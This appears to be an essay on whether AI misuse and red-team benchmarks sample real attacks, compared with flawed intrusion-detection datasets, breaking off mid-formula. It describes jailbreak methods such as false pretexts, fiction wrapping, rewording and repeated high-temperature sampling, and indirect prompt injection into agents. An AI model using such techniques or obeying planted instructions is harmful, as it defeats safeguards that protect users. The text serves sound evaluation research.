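# Do AI misuse and red-team benchmarks sample the attacks adversaries actually use?

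## What misuse benchmarks measure and what is known of real attacks

A misuse benchmark is a fixed set of test items that measures whether an AI model assists harmful use, such as drafting a fraudulent email or helping someone break into a computer. Developers run these benchmarks before they release a model and publish the scores in its documentation, and buyers use them to choose between products. Some public benchmarks have little left to measure because models already pass most of the items. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a suite that scores language models on five safety datasets. On three of its collections of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94%.

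If a model refuses 93 of the 100 requests on a public list, we can't infer much from that score alone about how it will respond to people who try to misuse it. Someone planning a fraud brings their own purpose and wording, tries again after a refusal, and may take part of the job to a different model. The score applies to them only if the items on the list resemble what they do. We can check this at least in part, because providers and researchers have published a good deal about how people attack and misuse AI systems.

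### From a test item to an attack success rate

Suppose a publisher's chatbot discusses the firm's detective novels but must never reveal an ending. To test it, the publisher writes a benchmark of fifty items, one per novel, each asking for the name of the murderer. The chatbot's reply to an item is called the response. A judge, which can be a person, a few lines of code or a second language model, decides whether each response gives the ending away. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful. If the judge counts five of the fifty, the rate is 10%.

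Published items contain a little more information. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives each of its 100 harmful items a short label, the request, the opening of a compliant answer, a category from OpenAI's usage policies and a note of where the item came from. It also pairs each item with a harmless request on the same topic, so a model that refuses both is reacting to the topic rather than the harm. For example, a request to plan a sham charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations.

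The simplest attack is a plain request. An attacker can also use a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or arranging a request so that a model complies with what it would otherwise refuse. For example, a reader might tell the publisher's chatbot that she is the proofreader and has to check the last chapter. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes most jailbreak tests as a set of base requests plus a transformation that the attacker applies to them. People can write the transformation by hand, or a program can search for it. Both count as red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it.

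Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark built to compare automated red-teaming methods, wrote the success rate for a single harmful behaviour *y* as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here the *x*ᵢ are the *N* attempts to elicit the behaviour, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response to one attempt, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The tester chooses the attempts, the judge and the settings, and each choice can change the result even for the same model. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of responses at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) because, under older judges that only searched for set phrases, length alone could change the rate by up to 30%.

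The judge needs particular scrutiny because it can miscount successful attacks. If the publisher's judge is a program that looks for the words "I'm sorry", it will count "Certainly, it was the gardener" as a success even if the gardener is innocent, and it will miss "I'm sorry, I really shouldn't, but it was the cook". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar case with real models, in which repeating the same unaltered requests gave a success rate of 100% under a check for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model graded the answers. Careful benchmark builders therefore test the judge first. Chao and colleagues, for example, had three experts label 200 pairs of prompts and responses and compared six candidate judges on them.

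### Four kinds of benchmark

Harmful-request sets are lists of requests a model should decline. The best known is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The full set has 520 short instructions, by the count in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. Zou and colleagues built it to test an automated jailbreak, so they wanted requests that most models already declined when asked directly. In their tests without the jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests and Claude 2 with none.

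HarmBench has 400 text items and 110 that come with an image. To write these, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. Chao and colleagues noted that sets of this type have faults, including duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil.

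In a typical cyberattack task, the model attacks software that has a flaw, working in a sealed-off environment, and an automatic check shows whether the attack worked. Cybench, a widely used set from 2024, has 40 tasks taken from hacking competitions. Developers have since moved on to harder tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

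Prompt-injection tests concern agents, which are models that act for a user by reading mail, browsing or running code. They test for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. Here the user is the victim, and the attacker may never interact with the model directly. AgentDojo, also from 2024, combines 97 ordinary user tasks with planted instructions to make 629 test cases. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instructions.

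Tests of biological or weapons knowledge look most like school examinations. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic compares models' scores on this test with those of scientists who answered questions within their own speciality.

### Willingness and ability

If the publisher's chatbot reveals nothing in fifty attempts, it may be refusing to reveal what is in the novels, or it may never have been given them. A low attack success rate fits either explanation, but the difference matters because a chatbot without the novels becomes a problem as soon as someone supplies them.

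Harmful-request sets are meant to measure whether a model is willing to help with a harmful task. Zou and colleagues counted an attack on AdvBench as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, right or wrong, because models differ in how well they can do such tasks. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model can do a harmful task at all, regardless of whether it would normally refuse. Most cyberattack tasks and biology questions are of this kind. Prompt-injection tests measure whether an agent can keep its user's instructions apart from everybody else's. They don't fit either category very well, because the planted instruction may be trivial to carry out and following it doesn't show that the agent is willing to help the attacker.

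Benchmarks that grade the quality of an answer mix refusal with lack of skill, and separating them takes extra work. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark organised around crimes in United States law, gave low harmfulness scores to Gemma-2B, a small model. Those scores came mainly from refusal rather than lack of skill. A separate count showed that the model refused outright between 62.9 and 92.4% of the time, depending on the attack, and when an attack did get through, the model could write detailed, multi-step answers.

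Large developers now report willingness and ability separately. To measure willingness, Anthropic put harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, to Claude Fable 5.1. It found 99.53% of the responses harmless on its consumer site, against 94.67% when the same model ran without the site's standing instructions. To measure ability, Anthropic can use Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights with looser safeguards, or an early "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. An attacker needs a model that is both able and willing, so neither measurement can replace the other. Neither measurement covers how many people will attempt misuse or what they will ask for.

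### Who holds the evidence on real attacks

Finding out which attacks adversaries actually use requires evidence from outside the laboratory. This evidence comes from incident reports, which describe particular events after the fact, and abuse telemetry, which is a provider's own logs and classifier results on misuse of its service.

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the public AI Incident Database, which held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Many of these incidents are accidents rather than misuse, including one in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and another in which a trading algorithm contributed to a market crash. Each entry gives a title, a date, a description, the system, the organisation that ran it and the people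 harmed. Other labels, such as the attacker's intent, are optional, and contributors fill them in unevenly. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems.

AI companies publish incident reports too, and theirs go into far more detail about what the attacker did with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is a similar collection of case studies. Both companies pick the cases, and Anthropic warns that its own "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI adds that attackers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages, so one company's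 report may cover only part of an operation. Other observers can supply the missing parts. For example, Anthropic traced one espionage case to a Russian-speaking operator, and Microsoft's threat intelligence team had already described in July 2026 how the malware reached guests on hotel wifi.

Telemetry could show what typical misuse looks like, but only the provider has it, and outsiders see only totals and extracts. Anthropic (2025) disclosed that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 for violations of all kinds. The most detailed extract on cyberattacks is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic summarised how each one was used and matched the actions, 13,873 in all, to ATT&CK, MITRE's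 catalogue of cyberattack methods. It banned other accounts in the same period, but the analysis includes only those it knew enough about to do the matching.

Providers also build tests from such data. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on difficult requests drawn from actual use of its products. Such a benchmark starts much closer to real misuse than one that researchers write from a list of forbidden topics, though nobody outside the company can check how close. For everyone else, the practical course is to gather incident reports and any telemetry companies release into an attack record, a collection of real attacks to compare benchmarks against.

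### What it means for a test to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot directly observe attributes such as intelligence or anxiety, and no single outcome settles whether a test of them is right. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called the attribute behind the scores a construct. They argued that the case for a test has to rest on many strands of evidence, above all on whether its scores relate to other things as the theory of the construct predicts.

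In a 1989 chapter on validity, Samuel Messick shifted attention to the conclusions people draw from test scores and the uses they make of them. He distinguished two main ways a test can go wrong. It can omit parts of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can vary because of something it is not meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance).

A driving test held only in car parks would underrepresent driving. Candidates would steer, reverse and park, but never deal with roundabouts, cyclists or wet roads at night, and making the parking exercises harder would not help. If the examiner also gave instructions in a dialect that some candidates barely understood, those candidates would lose marks for reasons unrelated to driving, which is construct-irrelevant variance. A test can have both defects, and a pass mark would not reveal either.

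In a misuse benchmark, underrepresentation would mean that whole classes of real attack have no items, or too few to affect the score. Irrelevant variance could come from alarming words. If the publisher's chatbot declines every message that contains the word "murderer", it will score well on the fifty items but also refuse to recommend a murder mystery. Chao and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts to their items to detect this. Stewart and colleagues looked for another source of irrelevant variance by checking whether models that are equally inclined to refuse still score differently on an item depending on which company made them. They use the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, which is stricter than Messick's. Under it, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

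On any of these definitions, validity depends on the claim someone wants to make. A set of harmful requests may be a sound measure of how often a model refuses blunt requests but a poor measure of how well it withstands the people who will misuse it. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the second claim, which goes beyond the requests in the set, requires the tester to state a threat model, meaning who attacks, with what aims, means and access, and what counts as success. Their threat model includes a distribution of harmful goals, which the benchmark's requests represent much as patients in a drug trial represent future patients. The publisher would have to read the chatbot's logs to find out whether its fifty requests, typed by its own staff, are a fair sample of what readers try.

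## How intrusion-detection benchmarks went wrong

Computer security researchers had the same sampling problem in the late 1990s. They were building intrusion detection systems, programs that monitor a computer or network and raise an alarm when activity looks like an attack. To compare these programs, they needed recorded traffic with the attacks labeled. They could rarely get it from working networks, whose traffic contains private mail and passwords, and nobody can be sure which parts are hostile. Researchers simulated the traffic instead, and detectors built more than twenty years later are still tested with benchmarks derived from those simulations. Other researchers analyzed the recordings to find out what a good score on them depended on.

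### A simulated air force base

DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the most ambitious of the early evaluations, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes how the laboratory built an isolated network to represent a fictional air force base called Eyrie. Software imitated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to other machines, and a few real computers stood in for thousands. The evaluators matched the volume and mix of traffic to measurements from a small real base. They then attacked a handful of machines and recorded every packet, the small unit in which a network carries data. The simulation let them attack computers without disrupting a working base and publish the recordings without exposing anyone's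 mail.

The 1998 recordings contain more than 300 attacks of 38 types over seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. For 1999, the evaluators added Windows machines, attackers inside the base, and stealthy versions of old attacks. Each participating group tuned its system on training weeks in which the evaluators had marked the attacks, then ran it on unmarked test weeks and sent back a list of alarms.

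In 1999 the best systems caught an average of 72% of the undisguised attacks carried over from 1998 but only 19% of the new ones, while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. By then more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 recordings, and some were using them to develop commercial products. Any quirk of the simulation could therefore affect detectors that were never entered in the original contest.

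### Traffic that nobody had validated

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) examined what the published accounts of the evaluations justified. His most serious complaint was about the innocent background traffic. False alarms come only from innocent traffic, so a false-alarm rate measured at Eyrie is informative only if Eyrie's innocent traffic sets off detectors about as often as real innocent traffic does. The evaluators had matched the word statistics of real emails and how often people used various programs, but they had published no evidence that detectors behaved the same way on simulated and real traffic. Real networks also carry a lot of harmless junk, including malformed packets and sudden floods of messages from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the evaluators had allowed for it.

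Eyrie also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated average data rates of between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four training days, although the base supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500 kilobits per second. A detector that examines fewer packets has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, and McHugh estimated that daily false alarms might be 10 to 100 times higher on busier networks. Lippmann and colleagues defended the traffic level as typical of what they had measured when the project began, but they attributed the low false-alarm rates to the light, steady traffic and to the three weeks that participants had for tuning.

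The evaluators sorted the attacks into four categories by the attacker's goal. The 1998 data had 114 attacks in which an ordinary user seizes full control of a machine, 34 in which an outsider gains a user's access, 99 that put a service out of action and 64 probes, which look for weaknesses. McHugh called this mix "surely unrealistic" because probes were by far the most common hostile activity reported.

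A detector's overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks it faces. A detector that catches 90% of probes and 10% of everything else would catch about 26% of attacks on the 1998 mix, but 82% on a network where nine attacks in ten are probes. Predicting its detection rate in use therefore requires knowing the real mix. According to McHugh, Lincoln Laboratory played down the overall figure, while DARPA wanted a single number for comparing systems.

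He also questioned the attack categories. Denial-of-service attacks can target a mail server, a web server or the machine's list of running processes. These attacks are similar to the attacker, but the traces they leave have almost nothing in common. A detector's good score on some of them is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the rest.

McHugh did not show that any of these faults had changed a result. His answer to whether they mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he argued that the evaluators were responsible for ruling them out, for instance with a pilot study. He accepted the poor results on new attacks, which hardly depended on the background traffic, but thought a much cheaper test would have produced them.

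### Packets that gave the attacks away

Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed how much the simulation could matter. For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, they deliberately wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It read only one byte, a number between 0 and 255, from the packet that opens each incoming connection. It recorded which values occurred during an attack-free training week, then raised an alarm in the test weeks whenever a new value appeared.

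The detector caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms, when the byte was the third part of the sender's network address. The four best systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect when allowed 100 false alarms.

The detector did so well because connections to Eyrie in the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any attacker used an address it hadn't seen before. Mahoney and Chan also recorded traffic at a university department's server, where they counted 24,924 outside addresses and new ones kept appearing. Public web servers are meant to accept connections from new addresses, so a detector that treats each one as an attacker would be useless there.

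Detectors could also spot attacks from the time-to-live value, a counter that routers reduce so that lost packets eventually expire. Hostile packets often carried a value one lower than ordinary packets, apparently because the laboratory had generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines. A detector that checked only this value caught 24 attacks with four false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan then mixed the university's traffic into the simulation and repeated the test. The address rule now caught nothing, and the time-to-live rule caught five attacks and raised 43 false alarms. The real traffic came from one server, about three years after the simulation, so some of the difference may be due to the place and date. Those factors affect the size of the difference more than its cause, because an unfamiliar address isn't evidence of an attack on a public server in any year.

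This is an unusually clear case of construct-irrelevant variance. Detectors scored higher when they could recognise patterns specific to the simulator, which could happen without anyone cheating. A program that learns from examples will use whatever separates the two groups in its training data, just as a model might refuse a test item because of an alarming word.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

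In 1999 a data-mining conference held a contest, the KDD Cup, using a processed version of the 1998 recordings. The resulting dataset, KDD Cup 99, is a table in which each row describes one connection by 41 features, such as the number of failed logins, and labels it as normal or as a particular attack. People could now work on intrusion detection with standard machine-learning software and little knowledge of networks. The features left out the time-to-live value and the other packet details that Mahoney and Chan later showed to be give-aways, so KDD Cup 99 didn't have that fault, but it had another that anyone could have found by counting.

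*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found that about 78% of the 4.9 million training rows and 75% of the 311,027 test rows repeated other rows. Most of the repeated rows were attacks, and removing duplicates cut the attack rows in the training set from 3.9 million to 262,178. An attack that floods a machine with traffic can generate a huge number of nearly identical connections, while a break-in may need only one. Two flooding attacks made up more than 71% of the test set. The overall score therefore depended heavily on detecting floods and very little on detecting break-ins, which usually do more harm.

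Duplicate rows could also lower the score of a reasonable method. Tavallaee and colleagues tested a support vector machine that classified only 65% of the original test set correctly, largely because it misclassified one very common row. It was the only method they tested whose score improved on their revised test set, where that row appeared once.

The remaining rows were mostly easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard methods three times each, on different samples of 50,000 rows, and used the 21 resulting classifiers to label the full dataset. All 21 correctly labeled 98% of the training rows and 87% of the test rows. Many published papers had drawn both their training and their test data from the training rows, so a paper could report 98% accuracy without improving on standard methods.

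Their replacement, NSL-KDD, has 125,973 training rows and 22,544 test rows. It has no duplicates and contains a larger share of the rows that the 21 classifiers often misclassified. These changes make it better for comparing methods, but selecting rows by classifier error does not bring the mix closer to what attackers do. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that some of McHugh's objections still applied, and offered the dataset because researchers had few public alternatives.

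CICIDS2017, a later simulation from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, gave researchers more recent traffic. In 2021 Engelen and colleagues reported errors in how the dataset groups packets into flows, which are records of an exchange between two machines, and in how it labels those flows. If a harmless flow is labeled as an attack, a detector is scored as wrong for classifying it as harmless and right for classifying it as an attack.

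### Why most alarms can be false

Even a perfectly labelled dataset can mislead if it contains a much higher proportion of attacks than real network activity does. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows why, using a hypothetical small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate, the share of records with traces of an intrusion, is 20 in a million.

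Let *I* mean that a record is part of an intrusion and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. Tests usually report the detection rate, *P*(*A*|*I*), and the false-alarm rate, *P*(*A*|¬*I*), which is the share of innocent records that set off an alarm. The person on duty needs to know *P*(*I*|*A*), the chance that an alarm is genuine. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

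Suppose the detector never misses an intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 innocent record in 100,000. Then

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.00001}\approx 0.67$$

and two alarms in three are genuine. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, which sounds respectable, the second term in the denominator becomes a hundred times larger:

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{0.00002\times 1}{0.00002\times 1+0.99998\times 0.001}\approx 0.02$$

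At the higher false-alarm rate, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, and better detection would not raise that share because the detector already catches every intrusion. Missing some intrusions would reduce the share surprisingly little. At the lower false-alarm rate, if a detector catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still genuine.

DARPA had set its researchers a false-alarm target of 0.1%, the 1 in 1,000 used in the second calculation. KDD Cup 99 would have hidden the problem because about 80% of its training rows are attacks. At that base rate, the same perfect detector with the same false-alarm rate would be right in more than 99.9% of its alarms.

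Some critics replied that a detector can discard most traffic as irrelevant before it makes any difficult decisions, so attacks are less rare among the cases that remain. McHugh partly agreed, and concluded that a target of 0.1% means little unless its unit is specified, since counting packets, connections or log records gives very different totals.

How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on the question in computer security and turned to studies of operators in settings like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. An AI company that screens millions of conversations for rare misuse has to make the same calculation.

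### High scores and few users

Tavallaee and colleagues noted that by the late 2000s researchers were reporting anomaly detectors that caught 98% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate, yet few commercial products used anomaly detection. At Axelsson's base rate, only about one in 500 alarms from such a detector would be genuine.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined this gap between laboratory results and operational use in 2010. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) summarise Sommer and Paxson's explanation in *Network Intrusion Datasets*. Errors have worse consequences in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning, traffic varies enormously, and when a detector flags something unusual, operators often can't tell from its output what the activity means. Researchers also lacked good data for evaluation. On this account, better benchmarks alone would not have put the detectors into service,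 but they might have shown sooner that the detectors weren't ready.

The gap was slow to close. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) found that security teams still read through logs by hand and relied mainly on rules and on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks.

### What researchers tried next

Lincoln Laboratory moved from publishing recordings to building LARIAT, a test bed that other people could run. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann described it in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* and intended it for operational users as well as researchers.

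Another approach keeps the real background traffic and simulates only the attacks. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018) presents ID2T, a tool that takes a recording from an actual network and inserts labelled attacks that imitate its statistical properties. This addresses the give-away packets, and users can add new attacks without rebuilding a whole dataset. But the tool can't guarantee that the original recording was free of attacks, and it only approximates attacks that would change how the rest of the network behaves, such as floods.

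MITRE evaluates commercial products by having testers imitate known groups of attackers. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these exercises depend on dated intelligence reports and follow publicly documented steps, so vendors can tune their products in advance.

In the StealthCup competition, 52 people in 12 teams attacked a realistic company network connected to industrial control equipment. Teams lost points for each alarm they triggered, and more for serious alarms, so the winners were the teams that best avoided detection, regardless of speed. Competitors saw the alarms almost immediately and could start again on a fresh copy of the network with new passwords. This let them notice when a method had failed and try another, which is impossible with recorded attacks. The detectors raised alarms but did not block anything.

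The teams used 32 attack techniques, and 11 of them escaped every detector in every configuration. The open-source detectors had false-positive rates above 90%. The commercial ones raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Kern and colleagues then compared the competition with a security advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking group. All 28 of the group's techniques that could apply to the test network had appeared in the competition, 19 of them in the teams' written accounts and nine in forensic traces.

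This comparison with a real adversary is the best evidence in StealthCup's favour, and few benchmark builders make one. However, it covers only one group, and it shows that the techniques occurred, not that they occurred in realistic proportions. Every team started from a computer already inside the network, so the competition did not test how attackers get in. The network also had very few simulated users, so its false-alarm figures are hard to apply to a busy office, a problem similar to the one at Eyrie.

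### Why old datasets stay in use

Kern and colleagues report that researchers still widely use NSL-KDD, whose traffic dates from 1998, and CICIDS2017. Convenience explains much of this. Garcia Cordero and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset works immediately, while tools that generate traffic often require complicated equipment. Fixed data also makes comparisons fair, because detectors face the same test. But Goldschmidt and Chudá note that while a dataset has to stay the same to be a fair benchmark, it becomes less realistic each year that it does. They found 89 public datasets released up to 2023, and suspect that the main obstacle is now that researchers don't know which datasets exist, rather than a shortage of data.

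Mahoney and Chan argued, reasonably, that an old attack is nearly as good a test as a recent one for a detector that learns only what normal traffic looks like, since it has no prior knowledge of any attack. The argument doesn't extend to old background traffic, because a detector trained on the normal traffic of 1999 would flag almost everything on a modern network as abnormal.

### Six faults to look for

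Each of the problems in these datasets could occur in an AI misuse benchmark.

| Fault | How it distorts the score | What to look for in a misuse benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Give-away artefacts | The system succeeds by reacting to a cue that has nothing to do with harm | Words, formats or lengths that separate harmful items from harmless ones |
| Duplicates | One kind of attack counts many times over | Items that repeat the same request in slightly different words |
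| Unjustified categories | The average reflects the designer's choice of headings and item counts | Categories that nobody has compared with real attacks |
| Unrealistic base rates | False alarms and wrongful refusals look less important than they are | A far higher share of harmful requests than in real use, or no harmless requests at all |
| Ageing attacks | The system passes on methods that its developers have already dealt with | Items that nobody has revised since attackers changed their methods |
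| Attackers who do not adapt | A defence looks strong because nobody has tried to get round it | Fixed attacks whose authors never saw the defence they are testing |

Give-aways and duplicates are the easiest to check, since most of the evidence is in the benchmark itself. An assessor needs information about real use and misuse to judge the categories, the base rate and the age of the attacks. Adaptation takes the most work to check, because someone has to attack the system, see what happens and try again.

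### Where the comparison with AI misuse is weak

An intrusion detector is separate from the attack it monitors for, so if it misses one, the damage depends on the attacker's tools and the target's defences. A language model is both the tool and the safeguard, because someone who wants help with a fraud needs work from the same model that can refuse to do it. The damage from a wrong decision therefore depends partly on how capable the model is, a factor that DARPA's scoring did not need to include. A fraudster can also take a refused request to another model, whereas an intruder who wants the files at Eyrie has to get past Eyrie's defences.

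Indirect prompt injection is the closest match to intrusion detection, because the system has to recognise hostile material as it arrives. But a detector that misses a hostile packet only fails to raise an alert, while an agent that misses planted instructions carries them out.

The other difference is that people attack language models in ordinary language. Packets have fixed fields, so Mahoney and Chan could test one byte at a time, and Tavallaee and colleagues could find duplicates by comparing rows. Harmful requests have no fixed fields, so someone has to judge whether two differently worded requests are the same attack.

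Intent is unclear much more often in language than in network traffic, because the words of a request often don't reveal its purpose. For example, a real proofreader and a reader pretending to be one can send a publisher's chatbot exactly the same message. Lincoln Laboratory knew which packets were hostile because it had sent them. Intent was sometimes unclear on networks too, and McHugh noted that a probe may be routine or the first step of a break-in.

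## Deciding which attacks a test score must stand for

The single detection rate that DARPA wanted depended on a mix of attacks that nobody had matched to those on real networks. An attack success rate for a language model can have the same weakness. If the publisher's chatbot gives away two of the fifty endings in its test, the rate is 4%. Someone might use that figure to describe how the chatbot did on those fifty questions, to forecast what will happen when thousands of readers try to learn an ending, or to argue that the chatbot is safer than a rival's.

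These uses need different evidence, so judging a benchmark starts with writing down the claim its score is meant to support.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate. The quantity it estimates depends on all three parts of the threat model: the success criteria, the distribution over goals (what attackers want and how often they want it) and the conditions of attack. In simplified notation, the quantity is

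$$\alpha=\Pr_{g\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,s\big(R_{\mathcal C}(g),\,g\big)=1\,\big]$$

Here *g* is a goal drawn from the distribution 𝒟, *R*(*g*) is the responses an attacker obtains while pursuing that goal under conditions 𝒞, and *s* equals 1 if those responses meet the success criteria. The definition must also specify how to combine several attempts at the same goal.

Nobody can observe α directly. The tester uses a judge in place of *s*, a list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a particular set-up in place of 𝒞, and any of these may be a poor match for what it replaces. The publisher may care whether a reader could now identify the murderer, but its judge only searches for a name. The test gives all fifty novels equal weight, though most readers may ask about this month's bestseller. The tester also makes each request only once, whereas readers can ask again after a refusal.

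Precise definitions are not enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus". The resulting rate would be easy to measure accurately but would have nothing to do with safety.

### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity means each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

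Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. An attack that varied the model's text-generation settings scored 89%, while the automated jailbreak that Zou and colleagues had tested on AdvBench scored 31%. But the first attack picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second had only one response. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, 392 tries give about a 98% chance of at least one.

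To see how much repetition alone could explain, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 chat models the 100 harmful requests from the original study, called MaliciousInstruct, without rewording them. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of the study's 49 settings, then added runs at higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random. On the 13B model, about 20% of single responses counted as harmful under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 49 tries increased with temperature.

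Both results can hold because different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. Now suppose every request has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on each try. The single-try rate is still 20%, but 49 tries will almost certainly succeed on all 100. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern, giving more requests at least a small chance of success.

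Repeating a request also rivaled elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat another set of 160 requests, sending each one 50 times at a high temperature, and got at least one harmful response to 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

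Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that wraps it in fiction by 64% to 32%. The researchers then collected five responses from the fiction attack instead of one and cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one. The fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. Cutting the searches also reduced the variety of wordings tried, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

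A best-of-49 rate still correctly describes the chances of a determined reader, who can ask for an ending 49 times. The single-try rate describes someone who gives up after one refusal. Anyone making a claim from either rate has to state which reader it is about.

Measurement validity can fail even when the comparison makes sense. The set of 160 requests includes ten under "political activities", which were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with the policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Answering the two allowed requests doesn't violate the policy, but it still raises the measured attack success rate.

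Judges can also distort a comparison between models. In one worked example, two models each give a harmful response half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The expected scores are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of the second model's harmless ones. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

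### Why a clean test may not carry over

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses *Q* for the distribution of test prompts and *P* for the distribution of prompts the system receives in use. If the chatbot produces no harmful output during the test and the judge makes no errors, the result sets an upper limit on the rate of harm under *Q*, and a longer test makes that limit tighter. The result sets no limit on the rate under *P* unless something links the two distributions.

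A simple case with two kinds of attempt shows why:

| Kind of attempt | Does the chatbot reveal the ending? | Share of test items (*Q*) | Share of real attempts (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Never | 100% | 30% |
| False pretext, such as posing as a proofreader | Always | 0% | 70% |

The success rate is 0% in the test and 70% in use. The test would give the same result whether pretexts made up 1% or 99% of real attempts. Asking another thousand plain questions would only add evidence about plain questions. Including pretexts at a low rate might not help much either. If each of fifty items had a 1% chance of being a pretext, the test would contain none about 61% of the time.

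A link between the distributions has to limit how much more common any attack is in reality than in the test. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if attempt *x* causes harm and 0 if it does not, and let *M* be the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). Then

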